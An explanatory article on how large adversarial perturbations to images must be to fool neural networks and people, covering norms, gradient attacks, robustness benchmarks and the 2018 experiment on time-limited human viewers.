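# How large an image perturbation must be to fool humans and machines

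## What is a perturbation budget, and what counts as fooling a human?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a class, such as "dog" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled pictures. In 2013 two research groups, one including Battista Biggio and the other including Christian Szegedy, showed that an optimisation procedure can find a small change to a picture that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write Szegedy's paper, recounts this history in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). The altered picture usually looks much like the original to a person, which raises the question of how large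 the change must be to fool a person too.

Digital pictures store brightness in 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255, and changing pixels by a single level is enough to fool many networks. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that changes of at most one level cut the accuracy of CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions, from 59.13% to 1.48% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) trained an ordinary network to tell 200 bird species apart. Its accuracy fell from 73.72% to 0.15% at one level and to zero at two. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran the first experiment to fool people with such perturbations, described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They changed pixels by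 32 levels and showed each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds.

These figures differ by a factor of about thirty, which doesn't establish that people withstand changes thirty times as large. The figures come from different tasks and different kinds of attack, and the experimenters picked 32 to improve their chances, not because it was the smallest size that worked.

### Measuring the size of a change

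A colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, holds 150,528 numbers. If x is the original list of numbers and x′ the altered one, the perturbation is the difference, δ = x′ − x. A norm, written ‖δ‖, turns this list of differences into a single size. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest size allowed, so an attack may use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

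Most work on networks uses the infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value of any pixel. The main alternative is the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Papers often give the infinity norm in levels out of 255, but by convention they compute the L2 norm on pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Three grey pixels, with one number each, are enough to show the difference. Let their values be 100, 150 and 200.

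- One attack changes them to 102, 148 and 202. The changes are +2, −2 and +2, so the infinity norm is 2 levels. On the 0-to-1 scale each change is 2/255, or about 0.0078, and the L2 norm is √(3 × 0.0078²), about 0.014.
- Another attack changes them to 103, 150 and 200. The infinity norm is now 3 levels, and the L2 norm is 3/255, about 0.012.

The second attack is larger under the infinity norm, but the first is larger under the L2 norm. The infinity norm doesn't depend on how many values change, whereas each additional change increases the L2 norm. Changing all 150,528 values in a photograph by just 3 levels each gives an L2 norm of about 4.6.

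Pixel values also have hard limits. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, note that attacks clip their results to the range from 0 to 255, so a value of 254 can rise by only one level whatever the budget. An ordinary screen rounds to whole levels, so *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) left budgets below one level out of its viewing test. Rounding doesn't limit a network that reads decimal numbers, so one level is about the smallest budget at which comparing it with a person makes sense.

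Researchers give different reasons for capping the norm. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) says the altered picture should be visually indistinguishable from a natural one, and adopts the infinity norm because human perception is hard to define rigorously. Goodfellow argues instead that the cap keeps labels correct, since nobody has labelled the altered pictures and researchers reuse the labels of the originals. He therefore thinks the budget should be as large as possible without changing the picture's class, and calls the belief that it must be small enough to be invisible "a common misconception". *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) still introduces the limit as making the change hard for a human observer to see. A budget of 8 levels in a paper on networks is thus a convention, and isn't evidence that anyone has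 tested 8 levels on people.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack the attacker has the network's internal settings and can compute its gradient: for each number in the picture, how much the network's error would grow if that number rose slightly. The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every number by the full budget in whichever direction increases the error:

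x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error)

If the error grows when the first and third grey pixels brighten and the second darkens, a budget of 2 levels gives the changes +2, −2 and +2 from the example above. Changing three pixels this way has little effect, but when all 150,528 numbers change at once in the direction that increases the error, the small effects can add up to a wrong answer. The attack on CLIP took 20 smaller steps of this kind.

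Nobody can compute such a gradient for a human brain, so experiments on people rely on transfer attacks. The attacker designs the perturbation on one or more networks, then tries it on a different target without using any knowledge of that target's internals. This often works between networks, though Goodfellow remarks that the attacker "relies somewhat on luck". Many papers call this a black-box attack, but that term also covers attackers who send the target trial images and study its answers. An attacker with less information tends to need a larger budget for the same effect, and the one-level figures for networks come from attackers with full information.

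The attacker's aim also affects what counts as success. A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a face-recognition lock, who must pass for someone with access, not just a random stranger. Untargeted attacks can succeed more easily. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains both Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and that swapping one for the other is easy and fairly harmless. The swap still counts as an error when accuracy is measured over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Elsayed and colleagues, who doubted that typical people could identify a Chesapeake Bay retriever, merged some of these classes into six broad ones, such as "dog" and "cat". Their subjects therefore made an error only if they confused one broad class with another.

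### Noticing, leaning and naming

Claims that a perturbation "works on humans" conflate three outcomes: viewers notice that the picture was altered, they lean toward another class in a forced choice, and they name a different class outright.

Noticing that a picture has changed is separate from recognizing what it shows. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to judge fifty bird photographs each, consisting of ten pictures in five versions, from unaltered to changed by 8 levels. People did poorly on the smallest changes, spotted those of 4 levels and above more often than not, and succeeded over 80% of the time at 8 levels. This suggests that the detection threshold, the size at which an observer can just tell that a picture has changed, is near or below 4 levels.

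Other perturbations of the same size give different results. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) studies attacks on models that handle both images and text. Its viewers knew to look for perturbations but flagged only 27.4% of the altered images at 8 levels and 42% at 16. In a second test, ten people each saw forty images, all altered by 16 levels with one of four methods, and had to pick the twenty that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% of those from another. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, these rates rank the methods by how visible their changes are but don't establish a detection threshold. They show that a 16-level perturbation can be obvious or hard to notice, depending on its pattern.

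Leaning shows up in a forced choice, a test in which the observer must pick one of a few given answers. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of one photograph, each perturbed toward a different class. They then asked a question such as which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat, with no time limit. With perturbations of 2 levels, people chose the version perturbed toward the class they were asked about on 52% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The difference of two percentage points is the perceptual bias, and it can arise without anyone seeing a cat.

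A bias that small has no natural threshold, because detecting it depends on how many answers an experiment collects. Chance alone typically moves the percentage by about 5 points with 100 answers and by about 1 point with 2,500. Veerabadran and colleagues had 389 people in this experiment, and a laboratory study with a dozen volunteers might have reported no effect from a perturbation of 2 levels.

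Most readers will take "fooled" to mean that a person names a different class. The disruption rate measures this as the share of answers that no longer name the class of the unperturbed picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single perturbed pictures and asked directly for the class, people made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. There are exceptions at smaller budgets. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a house that observers overwhelmingly took for a road after a change of at most 8 levels, and a sea that they consistently took for a mountain. These examples were selected from perturbations that had already fooled a network designed to resist them. The pictures also came from CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels and show little detail even before they are perturbed.

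The thresholds differ because each outcome requires different information. A viewer can notice a perturbation from any texture that does not belong, such as grain in a clear sky, even if the texture resembles nothing. To lean towards one class over another, the viewer needs some evidence for it in the pattern, but slight evidence is enough if the two options are otherwise equal. For the viewer to name a new class, the evidence for it must outweigh everything in the photograph that points to the true one. People can therefore lean without noticing the perturbation, as many presumably did at 2 levels, and can notice it clearly while still naming the picture correctly.

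The available answers complicate this further. If the only buttons are "cat" and "dog", a viewer who saw a fox must still press one of them, and a viewer who recognised nothing will be right half the time. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) adds a "cannot tell" option for this sort of test. Without that option, the error rate in a two-way choice mixes mistaken recognition with wrong guesses, so it can't be read as a disruption rate.

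### Why "imperceptible to humans" cannot be part of the definition

Some definitions of an adversarial example rule out fooling a human. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) sets three conditions: the altered picture must lie within a given distance of the original, a "ground-truth classifier" must put both in the same class, and the classifier under attack must get the original right and the altered picture wrong. The ground truth represents how a human would classify the picture. This definition is sensible for studying networks, but if the classifier under attack is a human, the conditions contradict each other, because the same person would have to give both pictures the same class and different classes. "Adversarial examples do not fool people" would then be true by definition, no matter how easily people could be fooled.

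Elsayed and colleagues make this point and extend it to imperceptibility. If a perturbation changes the class a person reports, it has changed what that person perceives, so a perturbation that nobody can perceive could never fool anybody. This argument holds only in a strict sense of "imperceptible". People may fail to report a 2-level change when asked about it and still choose differently because of it, and in the strict sense they have then perceived it. Elsayed and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, with no mention of human agreement or invisibility. Goodfellow, a co-author, adds that the standard is correct behaviour, which human judgement only approximates.

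Definitions of "adversarial example" still vary. Wiyatno and colleagues require that the input look like a valid one to a human, while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says only that adversarial examples "often" remain imperceptible.

A definition that leaves out humans still has to say what counts as a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the clean picture, assuming that a small perturbation does not change the true class. They can check this assumption for hurried viewers by asking people with unlimited time, who generally still give the original answer. No better-informed human is available to check unhurried viewers, and Elsayed and colleagues concede that studying them would require a better source of truth than human labelling. In the case of the house that became a road, one could say that a perturbation of 8 levels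 fooled the observers, since the photograph was of a house. The 2025 note favours another reading, that the network which also answered "road" was agreeing with human perception and the benchmark was wrong to count the attack as a success. Both readings are defensible at 8 levels, but with a budget of 255 an attacker could replace the house with a photograph of a road, and "road" would be the right answer.

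A comparison of budgets therefore means little without the task, the criterion for success, the attacker's access to the target and the viewing conditions. All of these differ between the one-level attack on CLIP and the 32-level attack on people. The first used CLIP's own gradients, and any wrong class counted as success. The second was designed using other networks to push the image toward one chosen class, and people saw the image for less than a tenth of a second before pressing one of two buttons. Veerabadran and colleagues made a closer comparison, using a 2-level perturbation and a two-way choice. A network that had not been used to design the perturbation chose in line with it on 85.3% of trials, compared with 52% for people. But these are still success rates at a single budget. To get a ratio of budgets, one would have to raise the budget for people until they also reached 85.3%,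 which may not be possible without changing the picture's class.

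## How small a perturbation fools a neural network?

The earliest perturbations were close to the smallest change that a stored picture can hold. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) attacked AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would make AlexNet give a class they had chosen. In their printed examples, AlexNet labels every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065, measured as a root mean square (the square root of the average squared change) on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a typical change of about 1.7 levels, but some values probably changed by more, since a root mean square doesn't give the largest change, as an infinity norm would.

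A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced what became the field's standard illustration, a panda that the network GoogLeNet takes for a gibbon after a perturbation with a budget of 0.007. According to the caption, 0.007 is the smallest step of an 8-bit image after conversion to GoogLeNet's scale, so the panda image changed by one level. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be 1.8 levels, but GoogLeNet's inputs covered a wider range.

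### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the panda with a much simpler system than GoogLeNet. A linear classifier multiplies each of the n numbers in a picture by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each number by at most ε. The best plan is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score upward, and the total shift is

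ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average absolute weight. The infinity norm of this perturbation is ε however many numbers the picture holds, while the shift grows in proportion to n.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect because most of its changes cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down by ε, the average shift is zero and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²). When all weights have the same absolute size m, this equals ε · m · √n, so the attack produces a shift √n times as large. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, that factor is about 388. To match an attack that changes each number by one level, noise would have to change each by 388 levels, but a pixel's range is only 255. The factor is largest when the weights are equal in absolute size, and it falls to about 310 when they follow a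 bell curve around zero.

If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a one-level attack shifts the score by 5.9, while one-level noise typically shifts it by 0.015. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, the attack can lower its confidence in the right class from 95% to about 5%.

Experiments on handwritten digits fit this arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a linear digit classifier's accuracy to zero using perturbations with a root mean square of about 0.06. Random noise with a root mean square of 1, about 17 times as large, still left 51% of digits correctly classified. Each digit image has 784 pixels and √784 is 28, so noise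 only 17 times as large should be somewhat less effective than the attack.

Training on random noise is also nearly useless as a defence. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, an ordinary digit network had an error rate of 89.4%, and one trained on pictures with random noise of plus or minus ε had an error rate of 86.2%. Training on attacked pictures reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

### What the perturbation contains

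The linear argument explains how small changes accumulate, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that people don't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns are real evidence about the class. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from a picture x. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that the feature tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each picture. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

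Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each picture until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, and a picture of a dog might be marked "cat". They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

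- When they had picked the wrong classes at random, the new network got 63.3% of the test pictures right. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.
- When every class had a fixed wrong partner, so that all dogs became "cats", the new network got 43.7% right.

The 43.7% score is the stronger evidence. In that collection, images of each class always had the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible dogs would have called test dogs "cats" and scored below chance. The perturbations must therefore have carried information about real cats.

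Some perturbations exploit no useful feature, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of network weights. They should have little effect on other networks, and presumably none on people.

The linear account and the features account are compatible, since a network may add up thousands of faint but real clues. But they suggest different things about people. On the linear account, any system that sums many weak inputs is vulnerable, possibly including a brain. A brain is harder to attack because nobody knows its weights, but a perturbation designed on a network would still shift a person's judgement to the extent that the two sets of weights agree in sign. If the weights are equal in size and 51% match in sign, instead of the 50% expected by chance, the perturbation achieves only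 2% of the largest possible shift, but that is still about eight times the typical effect of random noise. This is a toy calculation, because human recognition is surely not a weighted sum of pixels.

Read strictly, the features account predicts that a perturbation has no effect on people if it leaves robust features unchanged. The 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues found at 2 levels is evidence against that strict reading. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a milder version, in which many non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with robust ones. A perturbation toward "cat" would then contain faint traces of what people use to recognise cats, so we would expect people to lean slightly toward "cat".

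*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these features either because their visual acuity is limited or because they cannot grasp fine patterns spread over a whole image. Larger perturbation budgets or enlarged pictures should make people more vulnerable if acuity is the obstacle, but enlargement should help the attacker much less if people cannot combine such patterns even when they see them.

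### Projected gradient descent

Real networks are only roughly linear, which limits attacks that take a single step. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the fast gradient sign method produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. Sixteen times the budget would shift a linear classifier's score sixteen times as far, but a network's gradient is accurate only close to the original image, and a long step soon goes beyond that region.

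Projected gradient descent solves this with many short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard white-box attack. It works as follows:

1. Change every number in the picture by a random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's error at the current, altered picture.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that increases the error.
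4. Return any number that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection. Numbers must also stay between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gradient of the error at xₜ))

where Π stands for the projection. (The attack climbs the error, and the word "descent" refers to the negative of the error.)

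For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. A colour value of 150 could therefore end anywhere from 142 to 158. If the random start puts it at 147 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, it moves to 149, 151, 153, 155 and 157. The sixth step would take it to 159, so the projection sets it to 158, where it stays. If changes in other pixels reverse the gradient, the value moves back down, which cannot happen in a one-step attack.

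The extra steps matter most against a network that resists attack. Mądry and colleagues trained such a network by replacing every training picture with its attacked version, which is called adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a picture is safe, since a better attack might succeed. Mądry's group tried to gauge this risk by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points for each of five pictures. The final errors for each picture were close together, and the group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Accuracy under attack is still only an upper limit on a network's true robustness.

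### Why the benchmarks use 4 and 8 levels

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the leaderboard that researchers now use to compare robust networks. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each applied only to the pictures on which the earlier attacks failed. The perturbation budget is 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier papers, where they were meant to keep the true label the same, not to estimate the smallest change that fools a network. By the linear argument, a lower budget probably makes sense for ImageNet, because a CIFAR-10 picture holds 3,072 numbers and a typical ImageNet input holds 49 times as many, which gives an attacker far more small changes to add up. Changing every number by the full budget gives an L2 norm of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet, even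 though the ImageNet budget is half as large in levels.

Some researchers consider 8 levels too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple programs detect nearly all CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 8 levels in an attack, and that gradient-based attacks seem easier to detect at higher resolutions. Detection by a program doesn't show that people would notice the change.

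Attacks within either budget reduce the accuracy of standard networks to zero. Without an attack, accuracy is 94.78% for the CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench and 76.52% for the ImageNet network in the table that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software. These scores don't show how much of the budget the attack needed, but the one-level results for CLIP and the bird classifier suggest that a quarter of the ImageNet budget would often have been enough.

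### How much robust networks withstand

Adversarially trained networks do much better, and their scores have risen a lot since 2017. The newest entries in both RobustBench tables date from 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the CIFAR-10 leader, which was trained with 300 million synthetic pictures. The ImageNet leader is a version of Swin-L, a large network design. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher ImageNet score than any entry in the table, from a network with a billion adjustable weights trained on a collection of more than a billion captioned pictures from the web.

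| Network | Pictures | Budget (levels) | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, as RobustBench scores it | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Standard network (ResNet-50) | ImageNet | 4 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| RobustBench leader (Swin-L) | ImageNet | 4 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
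| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | 4 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly higher accuracy than the table would suggest. It lists a Swin-L with 79.7% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4 levels, while RobustBench gives 78.92% and 59.56% for what appears to be the same network. The paper's results come from a random sample of 1,000 pictures, and the leaderboard's from 5,000. With 1,000 pictures, chance alone typically moves such a percentage by about 1.5 points, so the two results don't really conflict.

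Attacked accuracy also overstates the attack's effect, because it counts pictures that the network gets wrong even without an attack. The network of Wang and colleagues misclassifies 16.1% of unaltered pictures and 29.0% of attacked ones. The attack therefore makes about 13 more answers in every 100 wrong, whereas the standard ResNet-50 loses all of its roughly 76 correct answers. A person who kept the right answer at 4 levels would do far better than the standard network but only modestly better than Wang and colleagues' network.

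Further progress on CIFAR-10 looks likely to require far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% accuracy on attacked pictures. The researchers estimate that people would score about the same, since some attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. They also estimate that reaching that level with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. A better training method could reduce the computation needed, and they argue that the field needs one.

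### What happens when the attacker loses access

All these scores are for attackers who can compute the target network's own gradients. Mądry and colleagues also tested their robust CIFAR-10 network with perturbations designed on other networks, keeping the budget at 8 levels and the attack at seven steps. Perturbations designed with the network's own gradients cut its accuracy from 87.3% on unaltered images to 50.0%. Those designed on a second copy, independently given the same adversarial training, cut it only to 64.2%, and those designed on a standard network of the same architecture cut it to 86.0%.

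A perturbation that fools a standard network may do almost nothing to a robust one, even when the two share an architecture and a set of training photographs. So when people withstand perturbations designed on standard networks, they are doing something a robust network can also do, even though that network is known to be vulnerable to other perturbations within the same size limit.

Attackers without access to the model usually compensate with larger budgets. Recent transfer attacks on commercial models that handle both images and text, such as those in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, commonly allow 16 levels, which is four times the ImageNet benchmark budget and sixteen times the change to the panda. Like the benchmark budgets, 16 is a convention, and some of these attacks may need less. Their goal is also harder than causing just any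 error, because they try to make the model respond as if it had been given one particular other picture. Elsayed and colleagues used only twice as many levels, 32, on people, under much the same constraints.

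## Why did the first experiment on people use 32 levels out of 255?

Elsayed and colleagues chose 32 levels as a compromise. They wanted a perturbation large enough to have a good chance of affecting people, whose brains they couldn't attack directly, but small enough that a viewer with unlimited time would still name the original class. They describe this perturbation as noticeable on the screen.

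Elsayed (2021) said in the talk *Adversarial examples for humans* that "we needed to increase the perturbation" because the pictures appeared so briefly. The study tested no smaller perturbation limit on people, so it doesn't show that the increase was necessary. Elsayed listed both the large perturbation and the short display as limitations.

### Designing a perturbation for an unknown viewer

To avoid exploiting the quirks of any single network, the researchers designed each perturbation on ten networks at once. All ten had learned from ImageNet, and they covered six architectures from two families, Inception and ResNet. To push a picture of a cat toward "dog", the researchers added up the probabilities that a network gave to all of ImageNet's dog breeds. They then combined the ten totals in a geometric mean:

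P(dog) ∝ (P₁ · P₂ · … · P₁₀)^(1/10)

The attack raised this combined probability much as projected gradient descent raises a network's error. It moved in steps of 2 levels, so a colour value took at least 16 steps to reach the 32-level limit.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, the study's preprint (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), describes two further steps. If the largest change in a finished perturbation was less than 32 levels, the researchers scaled up the whole perturbation until its largest change was 32. They also kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks. In the main task, 32 levels was therefore the actual size of every perturbation, not just a cap, even where a much smaller change would have fooled the networks.

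The researchers also tried to give the networks roughly what a human eye would receive. An ordinary network gets every part of a picture equally sharp, but human vision is sharpest within about the central 5 degrees and becomes coarser further out. The subjects would be looking at the centre of a picture 14.2 degrees wide, so its left and right edges would be about 7 degrees from where they were looking. An attack could easily rely on fine detail there that no subject could make out. To prevent this, the researchers put a "retinal layer" in front of the networks that blurred the picture more the further it was from the centre. They took the amount of blur from measurements of macaque vision. The attack's gradients passed through this layer too, so detail that the blur removed couldn't help to fool the networks.

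### How large 32 levels is on these pictures

Before adding a perturbation, the researchers squeezed each picture's colour values from the range 0 to 255 into the range 40 to 215. This left room for changes of up to 40 levels, the largest they used, without any value going below 0 or above 255.

Squeezing the picture's range to 175 levels also made the perturbation larger relative to the picture. The 32 levels are 18.3% of the new range, compared with 12.5% of the full range. A perturbation would have to measure about 47 levels (32 × 255/175) to take up the same share of an unsqueezed picture's range. That is nearly twelve times the 4-level ImageNet benchmark budget, while 32 levels is eight times that budget.

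The L2 norm was probably large as well. Veerabadran and colleagues report a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels. Changing every colour value in such an image by 32 levels would produce an L2 norm of about 56, while the corresponding maximum for the ImageNet benchmark is 6.1. The actual norms must have been somewhat smaller than 56, since few attacks change every value by the full amount allowed.

### What the subjects did

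The 38 subjects came from the researchers' own institute but didn't work on the project. In each session they sorted pictures into two classes: cats and dogs (the "pets" group), spiders and snakes ("hazard"), or broccoli and cabbage ("vegetables"). The researchers had removed pictures whose overall colour or brightness gave the answer away. In the pets group they also excluded pictures with large green lawns or fields, because almost all of them showed dogs.

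Subjects sat 61 cm from the screen, and each trial ran as follows:

1. A cross appeared in the middle of the screen for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and the subject looked at it.
2. The picture replaced the cross for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions.
3. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, each lasting 20 milliseconds. They served as a backward mask, which cuts short the brain's processing of the picture.
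4. The subject pressed one of two buttons, at the latest 2.2 seconds after the last pattern (2.5 in some sessions).

Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

The researchers showed each picture for only 63 milliseconds because people who can look for as long as they like get nearly all such pictures right, so a small effect would barely show in their accuracy. After a short glimpse, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, and a perturbation can measurably increase the number of mistakes. The researchers also hoped the short display would limit feedback between brain areas, because their networks had no such feedback.

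A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, asked whether some errors might have come from people pressing the wrong button by accident, since the buttons for the classes were switched at random between sessions. The researchers had put labels beside the buttons and started each session with practice. Any remaining accidental presses should have been about equally common for every kind of picture, so they could raise the overall error rate but not create a difference between perturbed and control pictures.

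### Separating deception from damage

A visible pattern laid over a photograph could cause errors simply by making the photograph harder to see. To test for this, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. The flipped perturbation contains the same numbers as the upright one, so it has the same infinity norm and L2 norm. But a stroke that ran along a cat's ear now falls near its feet. If people made more mistakes with the upright version, the size of the perturbation couldn't be the reason.

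Flipping the perturbations makes the attack almost completely ineffective against networks. The researchers tested the pictures on two networks they had not used to design the attack, a ResNet and an Inception network whose training had included attacked pictures. With flipped perturbations, these networks still classified 85% to 95% of pictures correctly and assigned at most 1.5% to the attack's intended class. With upright perturbations, they classified 6% to 17% correctly and assigned 57% to 89% to the intended class.

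In the second control, which the researchers call the "false" condition, neither answer was correct. In a session on cats and dogs, for example, a subject might see an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog" and still have to answer "cat" or "dog". For these pictures the researchers raised the budget to 40 levels, or 22.9% of the squeezed range, and required success against only seven of the ten networks.

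Every answer in this condition is wrong, so the perturbation can only affect which wrong answer people choose. If it merely damaged the picture, people should be left guessing and would pick the targeted class half the time. A general preference for one answer wouldn't change that rate, because half the perturbations targeted each class. Someone who pressed "dog" on 70% of trials regardless of the picture would match the target on 70% of the dog-directed pictures and 30% of the cat-directed ones, an average of 50%.

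### Results by group

In the false condition, subjects chose the targeted class significantly more often than half the time in all three groups. The perceptual bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage.

Subjects also answered fastest in the hazard group and slowest in the vegetables group. Elsayed and colleagues report a correlation of −1 between bias and response time, but it rests on three group averages. They also compared fast and slow answers within the groups, which is more informative, and found a significant bias only among the fast ones. They suggest that an effective perturbation made people more confident and therefore quicker.

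In the main task, the right answer was one of the options, yet upright perturbations still lowered average accuracy compared with both unaltered pictures and flipped perturbations. The table shows how many subjects were less accurate in each comparison and how well the attack worked against the two held-out networks.

| Group | Subjects | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with flipped perturbations | Attack success, ResNet / Inception |
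|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 | 87% / 89% |
| Hazard | 24 | 19 | 16 | 85% / 87% |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 | 57% / 74% |

Many people took part in more than one group, so counting each person once per group gives 91 cases. In 61 of these (67%), accuracy was lower with upright than with flipped perturbations. If orientation made no difference, this would be expected in about half the cases. The difference in average accuracy was clear for the pets and vegetables groups (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand studies). It was borderline for the hazard group (p = 0.05), which had the fewest subjects but had shown the strongest bias in the false condition.

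Here, by contrast, subjects tended to answer more slowly with upright perturbations than with either kind of control picture, though only two of the comparisons were significant. The researchers attribute this to competition between the perturbation and the original picture. A picture of a cat perturbed toward "dog" still contains plenty of evidence for "cat", whereas a picture of an aeroplane contains little evidence for either answer.

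Another NIPS reviewer suspected that dogs and cats simply look alike in a brief glimpse. That would explain why people confuse them, but not why they do so more often when the perturbation is upright. It also doesn't explain the results in the false condition, where the picture can show an aeroplane, which resembles neither animal. A weaker version of the objection may still apply to that condition, because the researchers kept only pictures on which the attack had worked. A fox is probably easier to turn into a "dog" than into a "cat", so some of the bias could come from the pictures themselves unless every picture appeared in both versions.

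### How large the effect was

Veerabadran and colleagues, a team that includes most of the original researchers, report that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with upright perturbations than with flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The standardized effect, Cohen's d, was 0.66, so the difference was about two-thirds of the typical spread in error rates between subjects. Psychologists usually call that a medium effect.

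These figures come from the 2023 paper's Experiment 1, which is the 2018 study's experiment reported again rather than a replication, according to the 2023 paper's data statement. The two papers report the same 38 participants, the same 35, 24 and 32 people in the three groups, and the same display times, so treating them as separate evidence would count the same people twice.

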